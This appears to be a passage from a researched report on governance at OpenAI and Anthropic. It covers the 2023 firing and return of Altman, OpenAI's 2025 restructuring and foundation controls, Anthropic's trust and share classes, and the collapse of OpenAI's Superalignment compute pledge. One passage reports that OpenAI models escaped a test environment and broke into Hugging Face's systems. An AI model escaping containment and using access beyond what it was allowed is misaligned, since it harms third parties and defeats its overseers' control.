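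The review has weaknesses. A committee of the new board commissioned it, and the new directors owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed what it read. But the summary also accepts that the old board's public explanation for firing Altman was accurate, which would be odd if the aim was simply to clear him.

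Toner gave a fuller account in May 2024. She said that Altman had kept information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had told the board of "psychological abuse" and supplied supporting documents.

Witnesses repeated much of this under oath in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's suit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Musk lost because he had sued too late. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was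 telling us," and added that the board was hearing of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati said Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman denied being dishonest. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats over the affair, so they had reason to defend their decision, but Murati had pushed for Altman's return and still described him in much the same way.

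Sutskever's memo included one accusation directly about safety, that Altman had misled Murati about whether the model GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had believed Murati's account, and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The accusation shows what the directors were being told, but it is weak evidence about what Altman did.

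WilmerHale's conclusion and the directors' accounts may be compatible. If Altman had given the board false information about safety processes, a lawyer could reasonably classify that as a problem of trust and a director as a safety problem. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify on nonprofit governance, was asked to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and falsely told others that none was needed. He said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. McCauley likewise said that the structure depended on the leadership keeping the board informed.

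Some of the motives were less principled. Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023. That same month Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He and Altman discussed removing her from the board, which Sutskever supported at one point, but a few weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman. Control of the board was also in dispute, and some of the hostility was probably personal.

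We can still learn something about governance from the crisis. It was a good test of whether the board could remove a chief executive it no longer trusted, which any board might eventually have to do to enforce a safety promise against an unwilling chief executive. But the board was not trying to stop a particular release or enforce a particular clause of the Charter, so the crisis was a poor test of whether OpenAI kept its safety promises.

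### Could the board have held out?

One reading is that the structure failed because the board's legal power did not withstand pressure from employees and investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes Altman's reinstatement to Microsoft and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. A critic quoted by Guest and Meaker said that the directors "couldn't fire" Altman.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Altman and to refuse to take him back. After Altman and Brockman left, the board had four members. When Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the four votes. Neither investors nor staff could vote the directors out, so the board could change only if the directors agreed, which they did within five days.

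The directors seem to have agreed to Altman's return without having found the accusations against him to be false. Sutskever said he signed the staff letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, and Toner and McCauley were still defending their doubts about Altman in 2026. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, three governance specialists distinguish between reversing a decision because it was based on bad information, which takes courage, and reversing it mainly under outside pressure, which almost always damages the board's credibility. The OpenAI board's decision looks much more like a reversal under pressure.

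If the directors had held out, they would have kept the company's name, its models and any employees who stayed. Microsoft would by then have employed most of their former staff, and they would have relied on it for computing power. It already had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, told Confino that the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter". Much of the same work could presumably have continued at Microsoft, under an ordinary corporation's board and without a Charter.

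This makes Toner's remark about destroying the company easier to understand, but it also weakens her argument. A nonprofit whose duty is to humanity might be right to let its company collapse if the company had become dangerous. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, though he was sure this was not such a case. But collapse would serve the mission only if it stopped or slowed the dangerous work. Once Microsoft had offered everyone a job, the board could no longer achieve that by holding out, and would mostly have lost its influence over the people doing the work.

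In the previous section's worked example, a guardian has to learn of a problem, act on it and be obeyed. OpenAI's board completed the first two steps. The third depended partly on employees being unable to easily do the same work together elsewhere. Microsoft gave them that option over a weekend by offering to hire them, without acquiring any votes on the board.

The directors' legal position still gave them some bargaining power. Altman wanted everyone who had voted against him to leave the board, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman returned without board seats, and Altman had to submit to an investigation. He would have had little reason to accept these terms if the directors' consent had not mattered. However, the concessions were modest. Altman was back on the board in less than four months, and the investigators reported to directors whose appointment he had accepted as part of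 the deal.

### How the board used its power

Others think the structure worked as written but the directors misused it. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise OpenAI. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed, and said this was because the board was "inexperienced" in "board matters". He seriously misjudged the staff, even though he worked with them every day, and had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

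There was little preparation for such a drastic step. In his memo, Sutskever named several people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not know whether the directors had done so. He had not spoken to several of the people involved in the events he described, because it "didn't occur" to him. He did not often see Toner or McCauley, and neither attended every board meeting in person. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, part-time overseers relied on what insiders chose to bring them, in this case two executives with grievances of their own.

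The board's refusal to explain why it fired Altman was probably its most damaging choice. Employees learned on a Friday that a popular leader was gone, for a stated reason so vague that it could have meant almost anything, and over the next few days they heard much more from his supporters than from the board. McCauley testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The governance specialists on CLS Blue Sky Blog also inferred that several of the groups involved had not fully understood how much authority the nonprofit's board held. If so, the agreements about the Charter that every employee had signed did not prepare them for the board to use that authority.

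The directors had reasons for their secrecy. They were investigating Altman, whom they suspected of misleading them, and he could have used any warning to rally support or change the board's membership. Consulting Microsoft first would have given the largest investor an informal veto that the structure was designed to deny it. Publishing the evidence would also have exposed Murati, who had supplied much of it. These reasons do not explain why the directors had so little to say once Altman was gone. They could have prepared a detailed statement in advance, secured a successor who knew and accepted their reasons for removing him, and spoken to the senior staff within the hour.

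It is harder to say whether a fuller explanation would have worked. Murati had supplied the screenshots and later testified to Altman's deceptions, but as interim chief executive she tried to bring him back. If someone who knew so much preferred his return to the collapse of the company, a fuller explanation might not have persuaded the others. But Murati made that choice after the revolt had started. If the board had persuaded her and a few other executives beforehand, it might never have had to choose between Altman's return and the company's collapse.

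Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, go further and argue that creating such boards is itself the mistake. Critics usually complain that directors who answer to nobody will be too weak to resist investors. Fried and Reiter think such directors may also do too much, because nobody can replace them and no incentive ties them to their mission. They call the outcome at OpenAI "double trouble", meaning that the board endangered investors and also set back its own cause, and they draw a parallel with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. By their account, Altman's dismissal nearly wiped out OpenAI and its investors. Altman then returned to power, most of the old directors left, and the most safety-minded researchers eventually left too.

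Investors faced a real risk of loss, although the loss never came. The claim that the board set back its own mission is less certain, because it depends on what OpenAI would have done under Altman if the directors had said nothing, and they believed they were already losing the ability to oversee him. *Amoral Drift* quotes one former director as saying that the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". The attempt clearly failed to do that, but the people who made it fail are partly responsible. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the safety mission required it, which conflicts with WilmerHale's account.

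This reading and the previous one differ mainly over how much a skilful board could have achieved, which can't be tested, though they are often presented as opposites. A structure that works only when inexperienced, part-time directors manage a corporate crisis almost perfectly is weak, even if it works exactly as written. If ordinary competence would have been enough, the directors were more at fault than the structure.

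### What the staff letter measured

Another possibility is that a culture of loyalty to Altman and to the value of the company's shares decided the outcome, with safety playing little part. When the board acted, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of shares that would value OpenAI at about $86 billion, nearly three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk, and it went ahead after he returned.

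Employees who carried out the letter's threat to leave for Microsoft would have given up the sale and any shares they had not yet earned, unless Microsoft made up the difference. But signing the letter carried little risk, because nobody would have to leave if the threat succeeded. Employees who cared only about money therefore had good reason to sign, as did those who cared only about keeping Altman, so we can't infer from the signatures which motive was stronger.

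At least two signatories gave other reasons under oath. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She believed Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart, according to a trial report carried by SarkariForms. Sutskever also said he had wanted to save the company. He denied worrying about his shares, although his lawyer would not let him say what they were worth. Both were speaking long afterwards, and people tend to remember their own motives favorably. Campbell's reasoning still makes sense, because once most of her colleagues seemed ready to leave, an employee who put safety first could reasonably prefer OpenAI under Altman to the same people working at Microsoft.

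Each signature on the letter also gave other employees more reason to sign. Suppose that a third of the staff would have left with Altman whatever happened. As their names appeared, staying behind meant working for a shrinking company with an uncertain supply of computing power, so others had reason to join them. Some people may also have signed out of fear. Toner later said that many employees were afraid of retaliation if they did not support Altman. A workforce with much more divided opinions could therefore produce a total of 97%. Because only 25 people did not sign, comparing them with those who did also reveals little.

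None of this measures how much OpenAI's staff cared about safety. The letter could have measured that only if signing it had meant choosing between safety and something else they valued, and the board never told them that safety was at issue. They were choosing between a leader they knew and a decision that nobody had explained, so even a workforce deeply committed to safety might have signed.

The crisis supports one part of the cultural account, that a board's orders achieve little when the staff reject them. A CLS Blue Sky Blog post compares the revolt to "informal unionization" and suggests that it could embolden workers elsewhere to defy their boards. The crisis leaves open the other part, that employees' norms will protect a safety promise when breaking it would be more profitable.

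### What one crisis can establish

The crisis shows that legal power does not guarantee control. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, but he was back as chief executive within a week. The directors had about as much formal authority over a chief executive as a board can have. They answered to no shareholders, the independent directors had no money at stake, and the law firm that later reviewed the firing agreed that they were entitled to do it.

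The same failure is much weaker evidence about whether such power is worth having. Suppose a strong board would win two out of three confrontations like this and a weak one would win one in ten. Somebody who at first thought the two kinds equally likely should, after seeing one defeat, put the chance that the board was weak at about 73%. That is a real shift from 50%, but it leaves more than one chance in four that the board was strong and lost a fight it would usually win. These figures are invented, and real boards differ in more ways than this, but no single case could settle the matter.

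An open confrontation also cannot reveal the plans that executives never propose because they expect the board to refuse. Even in the November 2023 crisis, the board's power made some difference. If Altman had controlled the votes, the same four people could not have removed him even briefly, and he would not have had to accept an investigation to return.

Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the motives are still disputed three years later, and he takes the episode as a sign that the mechanisms for overseeing AI companies may be weaker than they look. Another confrontation would unfold differently, because employees at every AI company now know that a mass threat to resign can work, and directors know that they need a successor, an explanation and some staff support before they act. OpenAI has also since changed its legal structure.

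## Legal documents: what the structures at OpenAI and Anthropic can compel

OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their legal structures since the 2023 crisis. OpenAI agreed to new terms with two state attorneys general in October 2025, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 under a new charter with five classes of stock. Those terms and that charter determine who could lawfully stop a chief executive from breaking a safety promise, and who could overrule that decision.

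### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

After the crisis, OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly distributing grants, with little say over the company.

OpenAI could not do this freely, because it was a charity incorporated in Delaware with assets in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. According to *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026), the attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI at length and raised the possibility of blocking the change. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig also filed a brief in federal court on behalf of former employees, urging the court to take the limits of the nonprofit form seriously.

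OpenAI dropped the plan in 2025. In the 80,000 Hours interview *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer credits the attorneys general with forcing the company into a structure that preserved the nonprofit's power. Whitmer had campaigned on the issue, which may have shaped his view, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gave Fortune (2025) a similar account. Bonta said his office had investigated the initial plan and then the revised one, and had secured concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets. In return, he agreed not to oppose the revised plan in court.

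Investors still got much of what they wanted. The restructuring removed the cap on their profits and turned the business into a PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake that CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued at $130 billion. Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%.

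The foundation's control comes from its special Class N shares rather than from its 26% stake. The agreement with California does not mention that stake.

### What the foundation can order

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (MoU, 2025), the foundation's board has the "sole power" to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds the Class N shares. The board can also remove directors, but "sole" doesn't apply to removal, so others may be able to remove them too, though only the foundation could choose the replacements.

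The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create other shares that can vote on directors. These approvals would become important if OpenAI sold shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner.

On questions of safety and security, the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) must decide by the mission alone, and the MoU forbids them to weigh stockholders' financial interests or anything else. This is stricter than the usual duty of a PBC's directors, who have to balance profit against the public purpose, and than anything in the opening terms of Anthropic's prospectus. But it would be hard to enforce, because a director who wants an early release for the sake of revenue can argue that revenue pays for the mission, or that a careful company has to stay ahead of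 careless ones. The rule would catch a director who put a purely financial reason in writing, but few directors would do that.

The foundation's strongest tool is its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require the company to change its safety measures or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Otherwise, the company could avoid the committee's intervention by setting its thresholds high. OpenAI also promised a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings.

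The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified in Musk's suit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that requests for more data had caused other delays. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, called this encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee intervened. The company may not have pushed back because it accepts the committee's authority, or because the committee has asked only for delays that mattered little to it.

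Even so, the testimony counts against one common criticism. When the deal was announced, Weissman, a critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The old board at least tried to impose its judgment when it dismissed Altman, and Kolter's committee has since delayed releases without provoking a revolt.

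### Weak points in OpenAI's arrangement

Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If the company ignored an order from the committee and somebody proposed that the foundation replace the company's directors, those nine would be voting on whether to remove themselves. The two directors who serve only the foundation would need four of the nine to join them for a majority. Aprill thinks the final deal protects the mission better than the earlier proposals, but she said of the overlapping directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

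The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal, concluded that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". It also lists directors' outside interests. About two months after the MoU, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, also runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. None of this shows that a conflict of interest changed a safety decision. But the MoU's safeguard against such conflicts is weak, because it requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who counts as independent.

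OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board, a requirement that also appears in the Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He attends the company's board meetings as an observer without a vote. The *Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move, since OpenAI was then under heavy criticism over its safety practices. The motive doesn't affect Christiano's legal powers. He knows the technical field far better than most directors could, but he has only one of the eleven votes on the foundation's board.

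The chief executive also makes the first decision on whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks before a release, a staff group assesses the model and recommends safeguards. Altman, or somebody he designates, then decides whether it is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can intervene, but only if it knows of a reason to.

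This clause of the MoU entitles Kolter to the information that the company's board receives, but not to anything executives keep from that board. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes that led up to the break-in.

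The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation could probably fix this itself, because the MoU requires the company to lend it the staff, models and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. So if the committee lacks investigators, it is most likely because the foundation has not insisted on having them. The foundation may see safety as the company's job. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

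Some important terms are also vague or unpublished. OpenAI has not publicly defined a "safety and security" matter, although that definition determines the scope of the committee's powers. It also has not released the contract that creates the approval right. The MoU includes a promise that the committee will keep its power to halt releases, but it also requires the foundation to notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority. A court might have to decide whether that notice is enough to let the foundation weaken the committee.

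In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed twenty terms of the agreements. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. It considered three potentially broken, including the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues. The other four were unclear, partly met or not yet due. These judgments come from OpenAI's opponents, but the eight presumptions show how little even a determined outsider can verify.

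### Anthropic's trust before the listing

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, at the close of a funding round. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's five trustees are meant to weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders. The trust holds Class T shares, which let it elect directors. At first it could elect only some of them, but Anthropic promised that it would be able to elect a majority by 2027.

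The trust's designers also let a supermajority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls this power "a kind of failsafe" and the whole arrangement a "modest experiment". The required supermajority would grow over time, because the designers expected the need for commitment to increase as the technology became more powerful. The trustees could also agree on changes with the stockholders or, until the trust gained its board majority, with the directors.

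The trust gained its majority early but soon lost it. Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates the majority to 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another of the trust's directors resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), notes that the seat was still empty in October. That left the trust with three of the six directors. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally broke ties, so he would have won if the board had split evenly over a release he wanted. The trustees could have prevented this at any time by filling the seat.

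The same writer noted that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement that the trust appeared to have signed. Either agreement could limit how the trustees use their share. The public charter entitled the trust to advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else, presumably so that its directors could try to stop those steps.

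### Five classes of share

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve voting control for its seven co-founders (The Information, *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*). It filed for a public offering the next month and priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. Anthropic (2026) announced trading would begin on 19 November, and the sale closed on 20 November.

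*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, under the final prospectus, the Class T share carries the right to elect four of the seven directors, though one of those seats requires additional approval. The trust can also remove the directors it elects. The share has no expiry date, no claim on profits and no vote on general shareholder matters.

The co-founders control the other three seats through a company that owns a single Class F share. This share carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many other shares Anthropic issues, but gives no claim on profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that when most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among the ordinary shareholders. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained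 in the founders' company for 90 days.

The public bought Class A shares, which together hold the remaining 49.9%. The prospectus warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N shares, which have a claim on profits but normally no vote. (OpenAI uses the same name for the shares that give its foundation control, so the two are easy to confuse.)

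Anthropic's employees, apart from the co-founders, receive Class E shares. These have no financial value and, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), vote "only on certain limited matters". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes those matters as specified protections. The charter gives employees an unusual power, a formal vote on some questions about the structure, whereas OpenAI's staff influenced the outcome in 2023 by threatening to leave.

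### Is the trust powerless?

Critics doubted the trust long before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it under rules Anthropic had not published. It concluded only that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked, and a trust that investors can abolish offers little protection against them.

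The trust now has a strong formal position against outside investors. Its four directors can outvote the other three and dismiss the chief executive. If the four refuse to act, the trustees can replace them. The founders' 50.1% gives them no say in electing the four. The charter that loops examined before the listing also required the trust's consent to convert its share into ordinary stock. Public shareholders could not win a general vote against the founders even if they all voted together, and Amazon and Google have no general votes.

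The trust is less secure against insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. In the 2023 design, that power belonged to a large enough majority of stockholders, so investors who disliked the trustees' caution could have used it without anyone else's support. Stokel-Walker similarly found that changing the structure would require substantial agreement among several parties.

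Anthropic has therefore strengthened the trust against the group its founders feared would push for profit, but the trust is still vulnerable to what defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, a chief executive backed by nearly all his staff. If Anthropic's founders and employees united against the trustees in the same way, they could win without breaking any rules or making any threats. The warning in *Amoral Drift* about employees who hold valuable shares applies especially to this arrangement.

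There is still a reasonable case for the override. Trustees can make bad decisions, and nobody outside the trust elects them. A formal vote also settles such a dispute better than a weekend of threatened resignations, since it gives each side time to make its case. The vote requirement protects the trust from the founders too, because on Mowshowitz's reading they cannot overrule it unless the employees agree. That protection would be strong in a company whose staff cared most about safety, so the trust's legal security depends partly on the company's culture.

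Unlike the trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, the founders have mixed financial incentives. Each owned about 240 million Class A shares when the company filed, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, but each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding.

Critics also question how the trust chooses its members. Trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and can renew their own one-year terms without limit. Anthropic said in an announcement that the selection was made "in consultation with Anthropic". The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

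By late October 2026 the trust had four members and one vacancy. Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees are experienced and their reputations do not depend on Anthropic, which should make them harder to intimidate than OpenAI's directors were in 2023. But they would probably need expert help to judge whether a model was dangerous.

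Some of the most powerful outsiders have no vote. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.4%. Such companies are also suppliers, and their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its bills. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, and nearly all of its longer-term commitments are for computing power and infrastructure. Zinner cautions that there is no evidence that a supplier has used these contracts to pressure Anthropic. Microsoft also had no vote at OpenAI in 2023, but it helped bring Altman back.

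### Who can go to court

If directors of a Delaware PBC neglect its public purpose, a shareholder can bring a derivative suit, which is a claim against the directors on the company's behalf. The people the purpose is meant to benefit have no such right, so a user of Claude or a member of the public worried about a dangerous release cannot sue Anthropic's directors for giving that purpose too little weight.

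Enforcement therefore falls to shareholders, who generally bought their shares to make money. A shareholder who sued because Anthropic was too reckless might win a ruling that lowered the value of their investment. Some would sue anyway, and a disaster could hurt shareholders badly enough to give the rest a financial reason to sue. But directors could usually defend themselves by showing that they had considered all the interests involved, and Latsonas notes that Delaware's courts have not yet defined how directors must balance those interests.

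Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns most of the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that the PBC form gives boards broad discretion. Directors can appeal to several competing aims, which makes it hard to show that any one decision was wrong. This discretion can also protect safety. If Anthropic's directors delayed a profitable model, they could cite those aims to defend the delay against shareholders who wanted it released.

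As a charity regulator, an attorney general acts for the public, has no shares to protect, and can intervene before a transaction goes through, as happened with OpenAI in 2025. The MoU extends this supervision by requiring the foundation to give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change in the company's mission. The attorney general can hire experts to review such changes at the foundation's expense. Members of one of the foundation's committees must be available to meet his office twice a year, and the company's senior staff must be available every quarter. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone.

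The 21 days' notice gives the attorney general time to sue, but the MoU does not let him veto a change. He may decide not to act, because he has other priorities or does not want a fight with a large employer in his state. The first clause of the agreement keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California and refers to its expected growth there. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", and California's office is investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to the *Report Card*. Anthropic has no charity above it, so no attorney general supervises it in this way, although officials can still enforce ordinary laws against it.

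Private citizens find it much harder to enforce a charity's promises. Latsonas explains that donors and beneficiaries generally cannot sue to make a charity use its money as they expected. Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, did get his suit to trial, but he lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, or whether a court would have enforced them.

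### The same dispute at each company

Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model that the company's overseers consider unsafe. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee can order a halt. If the company refused to comply, the foundation could replace its directors or try to enforce the contract, and California's attorney general could go to court. At Anthropic, the trustees cannot order a halt, because under the prospectus they have no authority over day-to-day management and strategy. They have to persuade their elected directors to overrule the chief executive, or replace those directors and wait for the new ones to act. This might be too slow to stop a release days away.

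| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the chief executive? | The company's board, which the foundation appoints; nine directors sit on both boards | The board; the trust elects four of its seven directors and the founders control three seats |
| Who can change the structure? | The foundation must approve major changes and can give up its own control; California gets 21 days' notice of the most serious ones | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading; outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders |
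| Who can sue? | The attorneys general of California and Delaware; shareholders, on the company's behalf | Shareholders, on the company's behalf; no charity regulator |
| Who decides a release? | The chief executive or his delegate; the Safety and Security Committee can halt it | Management, under the board's supervision; the trust has no direct say |

The last entry for Anthropic is the least certain. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to leave such decisions to the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reads the filing as clearer about who can pause a release, and advises investors to test whether that authority "survives a missed revenue target".

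OpenAI's documents therefore offer a quicker way to stop a model and an enforcer with no financial interest, but they rely on directors who mostly also serve the company. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the business they oversee, but they act indirectly, through the board, and insiders may be able to overrule them. OpenAI's committee is more useful against a hurried launch because it can halt a release, while Anthropic's trustees are better placed to resist a gradual shift towards prioritising profit because they can replace a majority of the board.

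The legal documents are most useful for showing what cannot happen. Public shareholders cannot vote out Anthropic's board, and Microsoft cannot choose OpenAI's. Anthropic's trustees could not have vetoed the removal of the company's promise to pause, because its policy required the board only to consult them. When the documents give no one the power to enforce a promise, keeping it depends on the people who made it.

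When the documents do provide an enforcer, they show which actions the law permits but not whether anyone will take them. Someone who had read only OpenAI's bylaws in November 2023 would have expected the board to win. The current documents also don't show whether Kolter's committee would halt a model worth billions of dollars, or whether Anthropic's employees would side with the trustees against the founders.

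## What happened to OpenAI's promises after the crisis

Most of the promises OpenAI made in 2023 have not lasted in their original form, even though its nonprofit has controlled the business continuously since 2019. Legal control was therefore not enough to preserve them. OpenAI may have been failing to keep at least one of them before the board dismissed Altman.

### A fifth of the computing power

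On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised that over four years it would put 20% of the compute it had obtained so far into solving the problem. Compute is computing power, which mostly means access to specialised chips.

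The team never got close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips. *OpenAI #16*, on the blog thezvi, quotes a 2026 New Yorker investigation in which four people who worked on or closely with the team put its share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines. The researchers believed that OpenAI kept the better hardware for profitable work, but the company disputes this. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

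The pledge was ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth, in which case OpenAI was still on schedule when it disbanded the team in May 2024. OpenAI had also said it expected other teams to contribute. A fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 is presumably a small part of what it has now, so it may since have spent that much on safety work of some kind. But Murati, in her reported answer, doesn't seem to have been describing a slow start.

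The team lost standing inside the company between the pledge and the end of the team, although legal control did not change. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips, and he never returned to work after the board crisis. Five of the six sources said the shortage got worse after the crisis, while the sixth said the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

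If the sixth source is right, the governance and safety culture explanations both have a problem. The pledge was already failing under the old board, which included Sutskever and had independent directors willing to dismiss a chief executive. The board's powers were of little use because managers set chip budgets every quarter. Conviction was not enough either, since Sutskever, the chief scientist, had made this work his main research interest and still could not get the chips for it.

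Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". That fits the theory of relational contracts, which also predicts that staff will leave if they stop believing such a promise.

### Departures and dissolved teams

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever left, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) quotes his parting message to colleagues: "I believe you can 'ship' the cultural change that's needed." OpenAI then moved the team's roughly 25 members to other work. Altman and Greg Brockman replied that they would emphasize testing models under development over theorizing about how to make future ones safe. This was a different research strategy from the one they had promised ten months earlier, though it may be a sensible one.

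Other researchers were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including John Schulman, a co-founder.

The *OpenAI Report Card* lists four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. In February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded Mission Alignment. The team's members moved to other roles and its leader became the company's "chief futurist", according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026).

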